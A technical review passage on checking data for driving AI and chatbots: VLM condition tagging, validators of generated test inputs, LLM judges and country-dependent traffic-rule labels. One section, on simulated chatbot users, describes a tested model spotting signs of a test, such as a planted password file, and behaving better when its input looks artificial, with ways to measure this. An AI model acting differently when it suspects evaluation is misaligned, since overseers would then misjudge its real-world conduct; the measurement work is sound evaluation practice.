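| Weather according to the dataset | Correct by day | Correct at night |
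|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The average over the eight groups, about 63%, is of almost no use to a developer because the model's performance varies so much by condition. If the ODD excludes fog, this model is a reasonable check for dense fog by day but nearly useless for light fog at night. Two other models did no better on light fog at night, at 4% and 5%. People may also struggle to see light fog in the dark in a single frame, in which case a visibility sensor or weather records would be a better source.

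Some of the errors on clear frames seem to come from different definitions of snowy weather. Qwen3-VL-8B tagged 53 of the 200 clear frames as snow, and in 47 of those it also reported a snow-covered road. The dataset's label apparently describes what is falling, while the model seems to have gone by what was on the ground. Another dataset, *AnchorReasoning* (2026), used the same model with instructions to count lying snow as snowy weather, so the same answer would have been correct there. Both definitions are reasonable, but a developer who combines tags from the two datasets will have snow tags with different meanings. A more specific question, such as "Does snow hide any marking of the car's own lane?", avoids this problem.

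*AnchorReasoning* also compares the model's tags with human labels on 7,450 frames from American roads. The two agreed on time of day in every frame, on visibility in 88.7%, on weather in 83.6%, on road structure in 82.3% and on scenario type in 76.5%. If the errors were independent, all five tags would match the human labels in about 47% of frames. The errors probably aren't independent, but the true share must be between 31%, if no frame has more than one error, and 76.5%, the figure for the worst tag. Combining several fairly good answers is therefore still a problem, as it was in 2023.

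### Models that lean towards yes or no

A model with good overall accuracy may still favour one answer. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six open models on yes-or-no questions about driving scenes. On questions about bad weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM were both right 66.7% of the time. PaliGemma was about equally accurate when the correct answer was "yes" (67.8%) and when it was "no" (65.8%), but SmolVLM was right in only 43.8% of "yes" cases and 85.8% of "no" cases.

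If "yes" means that an image is outside the ODD, SmolVLM would miss more than half of the breaches and PaliGemma about a third, despite their equal accuracy. Rewording the questions so that "no" means outside is an unreliable fix because it often requires a negative, and most of these models handled negatives badly. On negated weather questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.4%, but the other five models scored between 37% and 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. Ordinary rewording caused far less trouble, with answers staying the same about 80% to 87% of the time. "Does fog hide the vehicle ahead?" is therefore a safer question than "Is the vehicle ahead not hidden by fog?"

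The researchers also replaced the pictures with blank ones. Some models refused to answer, but others gave confident driving advice. Any developer can run this test in a few minutes. A validator that answers "no" to every exclusion question about a blank picture would accept that picture as fit for use.

In another of their tests, they add fog, rain or snow to a picture taken in clear weather and see whether the model's answer changes. The six models changed their answers for 13% to 39% of these pairs. Many of the questions should have the same answer in any weather, so these percentages aren't success rates. A developer who wants a success rate should use only questions whose answer has to change, such as whether there is fog.

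All six models are small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results may not carry over to the largest models. But developers use small models for this kind of work because they are cheap enough to run on hundreds of thousands of clips.

### Checking large collections

*DriveWAM* (2026), which presents a model that predicts both video and driving actions, gives a large-scale example of using AI to tag the conditions in recorded clips. The researchers started with 306,152 clips of 20 seconds each. Qwen3-VL-8B used 20 frames from each clip to tag the weather, light, road type, traffic and a list of events, such as an animal on the road or a police officer directing traffic. The researchers then used the tags to select a training set of 100,000 clips and a test set of 1,000. The description of the procedure mentions no human check of the tags.

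Relying on a model's tags is risky for rare events, even if the model is usually right. Suppose 20 of 10,000 clips show an animal on the road. A model that finds 18 of them and wrongly tags just 0.5% of the other clips produces 18 correct tags and about 50 false ones, so only about a quarter of the clips tagged "animal" would contain one. The researchers called a tag rare if it appeared in fewer than 1% of the clips available for testing. They selected at most 30 clips for each rare tag, few enough that a person could check them all in an afternoon.

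Before running a model, it makes sense to remove recordings that can be ruled out from their metadata. *AXE* (2026), a technical report on an entry to a simulated driving challenge, describes first filtering a large public collection by country and vehicle type to keep traffic conventions and camera calibration consistent. Further selection, based partly on a vision-language model's tags, then reduced 9,924 candidate clips to 1,400. A country filter takes almost no computation and makes no visual errors, but it doesn't account for rules that vary within the country.

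Simple image processing can also replace a model for some questions. *AnchorReasoning* used fixed colour thresholds on the pixels of each traffic light to read its colour. This rule matched human labels for 97.8% of 11,318 lights, but it found only 42% and 59% of the yellow lights in two of the three batches. Loosening the threshold for yellow raised the share found in the first of those batches from 42% to 87%, but then only 6% of the lights classified as yellow were yellow. The researchers kept the strict rule for red and green and had people label the yellow lights. A developer can divide work between a vision-language model and people in the same way, but only after measuring the model's errors separately for each answer.

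### Choosing what to collect in a new country

Sometimes the check shows that too few recordings fit the conditions, and the developer has to collect more. Wu and colleagues, whose method looks for places with unfamiliar traffic signs, tested whether a model can make collection cheaper. They trained a sign detector on German roads and wanted to adapt it to Poland, Sweden and France.

OpenAI's gpt-5-mini described each sign in public street-level pictures by eight attributes, including its shape, colours, symbol, text and language. A program compared each sign with the most similar German one and counted the attributes that differed. A Polish warning sign that matches a German one except for its yellow background scores 1. A location's score is the sum of the scores of all the different signs there, and the developer sends a car to the highest-scoring locations.

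The researchers used existing driving data because sending cars out for every experiment would have been too expensive. They found street-level pictures taken within ten metres of each recording, used those pictures to score the locations, and retrained the detector on recordings from the top-scoring ones. They then measured the detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many signs it finds and how many of its detections are real.

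The detector reached about 0.64 with a quarter of the Polish training data chosen this way, the same as with all of it. It also did better than with a random half of the data. The gain over a random quarter was 0.043 in Poland, 0.054 in Sweden and 0.076 in France. Another method, which compared the overall appearance of the pictures, was less reliable and gave almost no gain in Poland. One of its top-scoring pictures showed no traffic scene.

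The comparison with random choice may overstate the value of the model's descriptions. A location's score is a sum, so places with many signs tend to score higher, and a sign detector should learn more from those places. A fairer comparison would be with picking the places with the most signs, whatever they look like. Training on three quarters of the Polish data, chosen by either method, gave a better result (about 0.67) than training on all of it. The researchers attribute this to redundant and noisy data, but it could partly be variation between training runs, which would make the smaller gains less certain.

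The cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Wu and colleagues estimate that checking a picture every 20 metres on all of Poland's roads would cost about $8,600. This is based on a measured average of 200 tokens per picture and excludes other costs, such as storing and retrieving the pictures. Even at several times that price, checking pictures would probably cost much less than sending cars to drive the whole network.

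Street-level pictures can be out of date or taken from a different angle. In one case a sign was no longer there when the test car passed, and in another it was not visible from the road. Sending a car to the location would reveal this, so the main downside is a wasted trip.

The method selects recordings of places that differ from Germany, so they are not typical of Polish roads. That is fine for training, but a test set chosen the same way would contain too many unusual signs, and the detector's score on it would not measure how well it works on an average Polish road. Wu and colleagues avoided this by testing on a separate tenth of each country's data, selected without using the model.

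## Checking whether generated inputs are realistic

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to record, such as a child running out from behind a bus in fog. Developers therefore generate these inputs by altering recordings, running a simulator or prompting a video model. Unlike a camera, a generator can produce unrealistic inputs, such as a scrawl that is not a recognisable digit, or a lorry that merges into a bridge.

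A failure on an unrealistic input is weak evidence of how the system will perform in use. Suppose a generator produces 100 pictures that a sign detector gets wrong, and 60 of them show nothing that a person would call a sign. Engineers who count 100 faults overstate the problem, and retraining the detector on all 100 pictures would teach it 60 wrong answers.

"Realistic" can mean at least three things, and each needs a different check.

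| Question | An input that fails | Who or what can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person recognise what it shows? | A smear that could be any digit or none | Two or more people, or a model trained on their verdicts |
| Could it occur at all? | A car that vanishes between two frames | A calculation, or a model that watches the whole video |
| Could it occur where the system will be used? | Snow on a street in Singapore | The written conditions of use, with maps and weather records |

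An input can pass one of these checks and fail another. A picture of a snowy street is recognisable and physically possible, but it only suits a test set for a place where it snows, such as Oslo. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a digitally altered picture of a dog, which people may still recognise as an animal even if it looks extremely unrealistic.

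### Can people recognise the image?

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels. This definition covers only the first question in the table. They ran five test generators, all of which search for images that a classifier gets wrong, against classifiers for handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ordinary objects. Some generators change pixels directly, and others change the internal code from which a generative model produces an image. One, DeepJanus, turns a digit into a line drawing and bends the lines.

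A total of 220 crowdworkers took part, with two judging each image, and the researchers dropped the images on which the two disagreed. They compared the remaining human judgements with the results of two automated validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. The network learns from the same images as the classifier, so it should reconstruct similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validators reject an image if the reconstruction is too poor.

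The researchers report 78% agreement with people and call this a good match. Their detailed counts are much less encouraging.

| | Digits | House numbers | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images on which both people agreed | 478 | 366 | 70 |
| Invalid according to people | 19 | 70 | 6 |
| Invalid images rejected by DAIV | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Invalid images rejected by SelfOracle | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Valid images rejected by DAIV | 138 | 78 | 0 |
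| Valid images rejected by SelfOracle | 60 | 47 | 0 |

Neither validator caught any invalid images of digits or objects. Accepting every input would have given an average agreement with people of about 88%, ten percentage points higher than using the validators.

DAIV and SelfOracle caught most of their invalid house numbers by accident, because DeepJanus produces black-and-white pictures that look nothing like photographs of house numbers. DAIV rejected all 76 of these pictures and SelfOracle rejected 75, although people could read 46 of them. The other four generators produced 40 invalid house numbers, of which DAIV caught ten and SelfOracle none.

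The validators make mistakes because they respond to small-scale image features, whereas people respond to what the image shows. One generator assembled "objects" from textures that the autoencoder had learned from a huge collection of photographs. The autoencoder could reconstruct them easily, but people saw a meaningless patchwork. Conversely, the validators rejected many legible digits because their backgrounds weren't completely black, while those in all the training images were.

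A recognisable image can still have the wrong label. Test generators usually alter an image with a known label and reuse that label for the result. On average, only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. For a generator called Sinvad, 90% of the house numbers were valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. In one case, a 5 had turned into a believable 1. If the classifier labels that image "1", the test counts a correct answer as a fault.

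Newer generators still have this problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. With the larger of two step sizes, people accepted 82 of 87 images that started as teddy bears, but only 46 of those still counted as teddy bears, so only about half of the 87 were usable as labelled pairs. Of the pizza images, 63 of 73 were usable. Only 12 of 87 handwritten digits were usable, perhaps because the diffusion model was originally trained on colour pictures.

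### Training a validator on people's verdicts

If people's verdicts are the standard, an obvious step is to train a validator on them. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues do this in *DEEPNAQQAL* with a fairly small amount of data. They start with vgg16, a network that can already recognise ordinary objects, and replace its last layer with one that classifies images as valid or invalid. They train only the new layer, using 70% of the images that people have judged, and test the validator on the other 30%.

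Invalid images are scarce, so the method adds slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies wherever a generator has supplied too few valid or invalid examples. It keeps a copy only if the classifier under test misclassifies it, because the validator will have to judge misclassified images.

The images of digits and house numbers come from the earlier study. The researchers also made a larger set of object images and had people judge them. They compared DeepNaqqal with DAIV, SelfOracle and four other validators. DeepSVDD measures how far an image lies from the training images. GPT-5.1, GPT-4o and the open model LLaVA receive the image and a written definition of validity. The table shows how often each validator agreed with people. The last row is calculated from the earlier study's counts and has no figure for the new object images.

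| Validator | Digits | House numbers | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| Accept everything | about 96% | about 81% | – |

DeepNaqqal is the only validator that beats accepting every input on digits and house numbers. Its lead on digits is hard to interpret because the test portion has roughly 143 digits, of which about six are invalid. An accuracy of 98% means about three errors, so the validator could be missing half of the invalid images.

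Generators that produce many invalid images give better evidence of how well a checker works. People accepted only 61% of the house numbers from DeepJanus as valid. Trained on some of these images and tested on others, DeepNaqqal agreed with people 94% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-5.1. People accepted 81% of the digits from DeepXplore, which adds patches and lighting changes. DeepNaqqal agreed with them 98% of the time and GPT-5.1 87%.

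DeepNaqqal's results are much weaker for a generator missing from its training data. The researchers left out one generator at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. Average agreement on house numbers was 81.9%, hardly better than accepting every image. DeepNaqqal still did better than that baseline for DeepJanus (74%) and DeepXplore (87%), which produce the most invalid house numbers, but it did worse for two generators whose images are nearly all valid. The researchers say it generalises well, which is fair compared with the other validators. But a developer who changes generators should have people judge some of the new images and retrain the validator.

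This needn't take much training data. Halving the data, to fewer than 170 images for each task, lowered accuracy by at most one point. Using a tenth of it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.3 points, which on digits removes most of the validator's lead over accepting every input. Extra invalid images are probably the most useful to look for, since they are the scarcest in the training data.

The general-purpose models made a different kind of error. One generator, DLFuzz, adds slight noise to digits. People found all 99 of its digits valid, but GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of them. It may have judged whether each image looked like a normal handwritten digit rather than whether anyone could read it. The crowdworkers had an easier question, because they chose a digit from a list or answered that the image wasn't one. Asking the model to do the same might bring its answers closer to people's, and would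 also show whether the original label still holds. Adding labelled examples to the instructions did not help in preliminary tests, because the models repeated the labels from the examples.

### Driving scenarios written as numbers

A simulated driving scenario is a list of numbers giving each vehicle's position, direction and speed at every moment. In *Reality Bites*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can tell from such a list if the driving is realistic. They took 64 scenarios from DeepScenario, a public collection. The scenarios covered four roads and four kinds of weather, and each included the car under test and one other vehicle. They made 512 variants by raising or lowering the other vehicle's position, rotation, velocity or angular velocity by 1%, and replayed every variant to confirm that it was still realistic.

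Each model assessed each scenario ten times. GPT-3.5 classified the scenarios as realistic 79.5% of the time, Llama 2 65.7% and Mistral 7B 47.0%. Those models are long out of date. In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran the same scenarios with newer models and got 79.7% for Llama 4 Maverick, 73.6% for Mistral Small 3.2 and 61.3% for GPT-5.

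Every scenario in the test counts as realistic, so the test measures only how often a model wrongly rejects a realistic scenario. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5 is a worse judge than GPT-3.5. Neither study shows whether any of the models would detect an unrealistic scenario, such as a car driving through a wall.

GPT-5 may have been right to reject some of the scenarios. They come from a simulator rather than recorded traffic, though the simulator has rules to keep them realistic, such as a safe distance between vehicles. A 1% change can also be large. The simulator measures position from a fixed point on the map, so a car listed at −273 moves by 2.7 units, which is most of a lane's width if the units are metres. The researchers' replays should have exposed the worst results, but whether a scenario counts as realistic still depends on what the rules allowed and what looked right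 to the researchers on screen.

A fairer test would mix recorded journeys with scenarios known to be impossible, and would report false validations and false rejections separately. Ordinary code can catch many impossible scenarios without a language model. For example, a few lines can reject a car that goes from 10 to 25 metres per second in half a second, because that is an acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times that of gravity. A model is more useful for questions that are hard to calculate, such as whether a driver would plausibly stop in the middle of an empty motorway.

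There seems to be little other research on this. *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) names only two representative studies that use realism to select scenarios, one of which is the 2024 test. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists many studies whose authors checked generated scenarios by looking at selected examples. This shows that a generator can produce good scenarios, but not how often it produces bad ones.

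### Filtering generated driving video

Video generators raise the stakes because they can turn one recording into many. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, describe a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that does this in four steps:

1. It takes the road map and the positions of vehicles from a recorded drive, and draws them as a simple outline video.
2. A language model rewrites the description of the scene for another time of day or kind of weather, and a video model fills in the outline to match.
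3. Another video model adds the side and rear views.
4. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, watches the result and classifies it as "Clean" or "Artifacted".

In the last step, the model looks for faults such as disappearing objects, distorted shapes and sudden jumps in time. Its instructions allow minor imperfections and require it to explain its observations before it answers. The system discards every video the model flags, which removed 3% of the total.

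The main text shows examples of discarded videos but gives no error rates for the filter. Ren and colleagues show that adding the generated videos to the training data improves lane detection, especially in rain and fog. This supports the system as a whole, but the improvement could have occurred even if the filter did nothing. The filter discards 3% of the videos, so if 10% had serious faults, it could catch at most three in ten of those.

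The filter also checks only for faults in the picture. In one published example of rewriting, a description of a suburban street lined with palm trees becomes a scene with snow on the fronds. A well-drawn video of that scene has none of the listed faults, so checking image quality more carefully wouldn't remove it. The video might be useful for training, since a car should recognise lanes in odd surroundings too, but it doesn't belong in a test set for Singapore. The developer has to check the requested weather against the place, preferably before paying to generate the video. A stricter image filter could make things worse by discarding scenes that are strange but real.

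*X-World 1.6* (2026), which presents a video model that generates seven camera views at once, reports measured error rates for a similar judge. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer relative of NVIDIA's filter model, on faults that people had marked in generated videos. They tested it on 60 videos of 30 scenes, or 420 camera views in total. The judge found 71.7% of the views that people considered faulty, and 73.0% of the views it flagged were faulty. When the researchers gave more weight to serious faults, the figures rose to 86.0% and 87.6%. Such a judge would remove most of the faulty views but leave more than a quarter of them in the data.

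Training the judge made a large difference. Each scene had a video from the old version of the generator and one from the new version, and people preferred one of the two in 28 scenes. The trained judge chose the same video as people in 20 of these scenes (71%), while the same model without training did so in only six. The untrained model did worse than chance, probably because it often scored both videos the same and ties counted as wrong. The trained judge's result is uncertain because there were so few scenes. Always choosing the newer version would have matched people's preference in 17 scenes (61%), which is within the trained judge's 95% confidence interval of 54% to 88%.

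This is a reason to worry about using a general-purpose model as a filter without training it for the task, as NVIDIA's system appears to do. Choosing the better of two videos is harder than spotting a car that vanishes, so an untrained filter may do better than six out of 28 suggests, but a developer can only find out by having people check a sample.

Physical plausibility is harder to judge. In *Physical Plausibility Prediction with Cosmos Reason 2*, Zhang, Hao and Jin trained a newer NVIDIA model to score generated videos from 1 (completely implausible) to 5. The videos show various actions, such as a robotic arm poking a stack of plastic cups. After training on about 3,400 videos that people had scored, the model exactly matched people's scores for at best 40% of the test videos. The highest correlation with people's scores was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect.

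An exact match is a strict standard, since it rarely matters whether a video deserves a 4 or a 5. A developer who keeps videos that score 3 or more needs to know how many videos the model scores that high when people gave them a 1 or 2. In two published examples, people gave one video a 2 and the other a 1. Before training, the model gave both a 3, so the developer would have kept both. After training, it gave both a 2.

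The choice of judge also affects the results. *LangDriveCTRL* (2025), which presents a method for editing driving scenes with written instructions, compares three judge models' estimates of how often the method produced a collision in the same edited scenes.

| Judge | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.98% |

All three judges found fewer collisions with this method than with its two competitors, but the highest estimate is 12 times the lowest. A developer can't rely on any of these numbers to say how many bad scenes remain in a test set without comparing the judge's verdicts with people's.

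### Comparing generated tests with real ones

A generated video can look right to people and still affect a driving system differently from a real one. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared several video generators for driving and found that those with convincing textures often broke the laws of physics. Visually appealing videos could lower the accuracy of systems that detect objects or outline parts of the scene by 30% to 50%. If a detector trained on real footage does badly on a generated foggy street, the cause may be flaws in the video rather than the fog.

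The most direct way to check whether a generated scene is realistic is to repeat the test with a real one. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes such a check for models that interpret what is happening inside a car. The researchers generated scenes with graphics software, drew a random sample of passed and failed tests, and had three people recreate the scenes in a real vehicle, which gave 53 pairs of generated and real images. For 89% of the features compared, the model was either right on both images or wrong on both.

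This is encouraging, but agreement can be 89% even when fewer than half of the failures are real. Suppose the comparison covers 100 features. The model gets 80 right in both images, nine wrong in both and 11 wrong only in the generated image. Agreement is 89%, but only nine of the 20 failures in generated images also occur in the real car. A tester should report the share of failures that are real separately, because engineers will spend their time on the failures.

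Developers can't safely recreate a near-collision on a motorway, but they can start from a recorded drive, generate a video of the same scene and check whether the driving system plans the same path in both. *X-World* measures the distance between the end points of the two planned paths. The average distance was 20.9% shorter with *X-World 1.6* than with the previous version, and the share of cases with end points within one metre of each other rose by 5.6 percentage points. *X-World* reports only these changes, not the distances themselves, so the results show that the generator has improved but not whether it is good enough for testing.

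Comparing a system's behaviour in real and generated scenes requires recordings, but developers mostly want generated scenes for conditions they haven't recorded. They can still make the comparison in the most similar conditions for which recordings exist. If a system behaves the same way in real and generated rain, that is some evidence that a generated downpour is realistic. It is weaker evidence that a generated moose on the road is realistic, because the generator may depict rain well but animals badly.

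### Prompts and simulated users

For a chatbot, the generated inputs are prompts, or entire conversations in which a second model plays the user. The three questions are still whether a message is intelligible, whether a person could write it, and whether the people who use this service are likely to write something like it.

A bank might have a model play 1,000 customers to test its chatbot. Each conversation might seem believable even if the set is unlike the bank's real traffic. The simulated customers might explain their whole problem in the first message, spell everything correctly and never lose patience, while real customers might write "card not working" and leave after the second reply. This is a difference in P(x), the mix of inputs, and a judge that reads one conversation at a time can't detect it. The bank has to compare the simulated set with the real one, for instance by message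 length, spelling mistakes, number of turns and the share of customers who give up.

A model can help with differences that are harder to count. The bank could show it pairs of conversations about the same problem, one real and one simulated, in random order, and ask which is real. A judge that guesses will get between 40 and 60 of 100 pairs right in about 95% of such tests. If the judge gets 80 right, the simulated customers still differ from real ones in some noticeable way, and its explanations may suggest how. A score near 50 is harder to interpret, because the judge may be bad at the task. To find out, the bank can give some of the same pairs to people, or add a few deliberately clumsy conversations and see whether the judge picks them out.

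A model under test may pick up signs that a conversation is artificial even when people find it realistic. These signs might include a company that doesn't exist outside the test, an inbox with only five emails, or a password file placed where the model could most easily misuse it. If the model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. A high realism score from people or another model doesn't rule this out.

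After each simulated conversation, the developer can ask the tested model how likely it was to be a test, and ask the same after a sample of real conversations as a baseline. If the model suspects a test in 60% of the simulated conversations and 55% of the real ones, it can hardly tell them apart, but if the figures are 60% and 5%, it usually can. The question itself may lead the model to say it suspects a test, so the developer can also remove a suspicious detail, such as the password file's convenient location, and run the conversation again. If the model's behaviour changes, the detail probably mattered, but the developer still has to work out whether the detail revealed the test or removing it just changed the task.

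## Checking labels whose correct value depends on the place

A driving clip can be clear and realistic but have a label that is correct only in the country where it was recorded. Suppose an American clip shows a car slowing down and crossing a railway line while the gates are up, and the label is "correct action". That label would be wrong in Japan, where drivers must stop before the line and look both ways.

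The correct value of most labels probably doesn't depend on the place. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) took 34 signs from the Russian traffic code and looked for signs or markings with the same meaning in six other countries. The share of signs with an equivalent ranged from 84% in France to 100% in Turkey. The share of labels that carry over is likely to be lower, because the study left out signs whose effect depends on the time or the type of vehicle, and some rules apply without any sign. Even so, a local expert who checked every label would spend most of the time confirming correct ones, so the developer needs a way to find the minority that depend on the place.

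### Keeping the scene and swapping the rule

Ma and colleagues needed such a test to build *GEODRIVE-BENCH* because they wanted questions whose answers differ between countries. They first compiled a handbook for each of six countries, with 20 sections on matters such as speed limits, roundabouts and bus lanes. They also listed 13 situations in which countries differ, with the expected action in each country.

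Next, a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, recorded the facts of each scene that a traffic rule could depend on: the road layout, the lights and markings, the other road users, and who might get in whose way. Recording these facts separately lets the developer see whether a wrong answer came from misreading the picture or misapplying the rule.

The last step is a counterfactual test, which checks whether the right answer would change if the same scene were in another country. A model receives the scene, the question and the matching rule from one of the other five countries, and picks the option that is correct under that rule. It repeats this for each country. The researchers keep the pair in the benchmark only if the answer changes at least once, which shows that it depends on the place.

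In the railway example, the Japanese rule changes the answer to "stop". The Indian rule tells car drivers to slow down and not to enter once the gates start to close, so the answer stays the same. A developer who wants to reuse American data needs to substitute only the destination's rule and, unlike the benchmark's builders, should keep the pairs whose answers don't change.

The dangerous error here is a missed change, in which the model repeats the original answer despite the substituted rule. A label that depends on the place is then wrongly validated as correct everywhere. A false change only means that someone spends time looking at the pair. Ma and colleagues give no error rate for this step, and their instructions may make missed changes more likely because they include the original rule and answer.

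The instructions also require the model to choose one of the four options, even if none is right under the new rule. Sometimes there is no rule to substitute. The handbooks for Japan, the United States and India have a section on railway crossings, but those for China, the United Kingdom and Singapore don't. When a rule is missing, a developer should record "cannot tell" rather than assume the answer is unchanged.

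### What "human-validated" means

The counterfactual test and basic quality checks reduced about 17,000 candidate pairs to 5,873. Claude then judged whether each remaining label was correct for its country. It classified 4,961 pairs as correct, 643 as incorrect and 254 as ambiguous, and the other 15 produced errors. The final benchmark has 5,053 pairs, which Ma and colleagues call "human-validated".

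People probably never looked at most of the pairs in the benchmark. Experts reviewed a random tenth of the 5,873 pairs, and according to the appendix, human reviewers otherwise decided only the borderline cases. If the benchmark kept every pair that Claude classified as correct, and experts reviewed a tenth of those, then only Claude checked about 4,465 pairs, or 88% of the benchmark.

It is unclear how good that verdict is, because the researchers reached 91% agreement with experts while tuning Claude's instructions and report no check on fresh pairs. They could have tuned the instructions on half of the sample and measured agreement on the other half. With about 290 pairs in that second half, a result of 91% would have had a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

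Even if 91% is accurate, the number of bad labels could vary widely. Disagreement on 9% of the 5,873 pairs would be about 530 pairs. If Claude was wrong in every one of those cases, the pairs with faulty labels could make up anywhere from none of the pairs it accepted, if it was always too strict, to more than a tenth, if it was always too lenient.

Claude also had less information than the human reviewers. Their screen showed the local rule, but the published instructions for Claude include only the country's name, so it had to rely on what it had learned in training about the law there. About 85% of the faults it found were visual, such as a misread traffic light (42%) or road sign (18%). Ma and colleagues take this to mean that few errors in applying the rules are left. But a judge that isn't given the rule will find a misread light more easily than a misapplied rule, so more of the errors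 Claude missed may be misapplied rules.

An error in the handbook could get past every step, because the questions, the answers and the reviewers' screen all draw on it. The researchers compiled it largely from Wikipedia and earlier studies, not from the laws themselves, and it contradicts their own list of situations at least once. In the list, India prohibits a left turn at a red light unless a sign allows it, but in the Indian handbook, drivers may generally make this turn unless a sign or signal prohibits it. A model would reach opposite verdicts on the same clip depending on which text it received. Ma and colleagues advise anyone building a real system to check the rules against current official sources.

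### What small models know about local rules

A validator would not need a handbook if it had already learned the rules. Ma and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and most did much better on the American rules than on the Japanese ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 97.0% of the American perception questions correctly but only 16.4% of the Japanese ones. It answered 82.4% of the Japanese questions correctly when its instructions included the relevant rule.

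The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25%. A score of 16.4% means the model tends to apply a rule from somewhere else. Japan's stop sign, for example, is a red triangle that points down, a shape that means "give way" in many other countries. A model that reads it as "give way" gets every question about the sign wrong. Road signs dominate the Japanese questions, so a few such facts may explain much of the gap.

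The prompts didn't name the country, so some errors could have come from misidentifying it. The researchers sorted about 500 errors by cause, by hand. For InternVL3-8B, 84% of the sampled errors in Japan and 77% of those in India came from missing knowledge of the local rule or failure to apply it, so naming the country would not have fixed them. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help either, and it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score from 58.8% to 50.5%.

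The next table shows how three of the models did when given different information. The researchers report results for the irrelevant rule and the whole handbook only by question type, so the overall figures here are weighted averages.

| What the model received | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, no rule | 58.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Picture and the relevant rule | 77.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
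| Picture and an irrelevant rule | about 58% | about 57% | about 57% |
| Picture and the country's whole handbook | about 61% | about 77% | about 73% |
| The relevant rule, no picture | 64.6% | 65.5% | 66.4% |

Replacing the relevant rule with an irrelevant one lowered accuracy by 15 to 20 percentage points. The researchers conclude that models treat any rule they receive as authoritative. The table supports a weaker conclusion. The models scored only one to four points lower with an irrelevant rule than with no rule, so most of the drop came from losing the relevant rule.

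But the irrelevant rule came from another section of the same country's handbook, so a model might get a rule about number plates for a question about roundabouts. A developer is more likely to supply a rule on the right topic that is outdated or from the wrong country. Such a rule would probably do more harm because it looks relevant and gives a definite answer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

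All three models did better with the rule and no picture than with the picture and no rule. The wording of the rule and the question must often be enough to guess the answer, so a validator can agree with a label without using the picture. A developer should run some pairs without the picture to see how often the verdict stays the same.

Another option is to train the rules into the model. Ma and colleagues did this by training a model without the handbook to imitate a copy of itself that had it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score without a rule in its instructions rose from 57.9% to 75.7%. However, they trained it on the 5,053 test questions, without the correct answers, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. Training on one country's law may not help much with another's. *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models via Knowledge Graph-Guided Multi-Task Pre-training* (2026) describes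 models trained on German traffic law whose performance on Austrian and Irish rules varied. A developer would also have to retrain the model whenever a rule changed, which takes longer than replacing a paragraph in a handbook.

### Larger models

These results cover only small open models. The best evidence on stronger models comes from *DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models on simulated scenes from five countries and named the country in every question. The table shows average accuracy on questions that involve a single traffic rule.

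| Country | Six commercial models | Eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 86.3% | 71.4% |
| China | 85.9% | 72.4% |
| United Kingdom | 83.6% | 70.1% |
| Australia | 79.1% | 61.8% |
| Japan | 73.9% | 63.6% |

The gap between the United States and Japan is much smaller than in *GEODRIVE-BENCH*, but the commercial models still made almost twice as many errors on Japanese rules as on American ones. The best model, GPT-5 pro, answered 86.9% of the single-rule questions correctly across all countries. Its score rose only to 89.2% when the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions, so most of its errors did not come from misreading the pictures.

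Combining rules was harder. When two rules conflicted, such as stopping at a red light and making way for an ambulance, GPT-5 pro scored 44.2%. Thirty human drivers scored over 98% on a sample from every level of difficulty. The researchers used the same ranking of which rules take priority for all five countries, and cited two Chinese laws for it. Some of the reference answers for the other countries may therefore be wrong, but this probably explains little of the low scores, because the models' average on conflicts in China was only about two percentage points above their average for all five countries.

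The scores of the strongest models may be too high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and a question stayed in only if Claude, GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro all approved it. These three models then had the three highest scores on single rules. People checked 5% of the accepted questions. One worked example in the question-writing instructions wrongly marks option B as correct, while the explanation below it supports option A.

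There seem to be no published results on how well the models released later in 2026 handle local traffic rules. They are probably more accurate on these rules than earlier models, but a good score on American rules is weak evidence of improvement on other countries' rules. *DriveQA* (2025), for example, takes its written questions from the driving manuals of US states.

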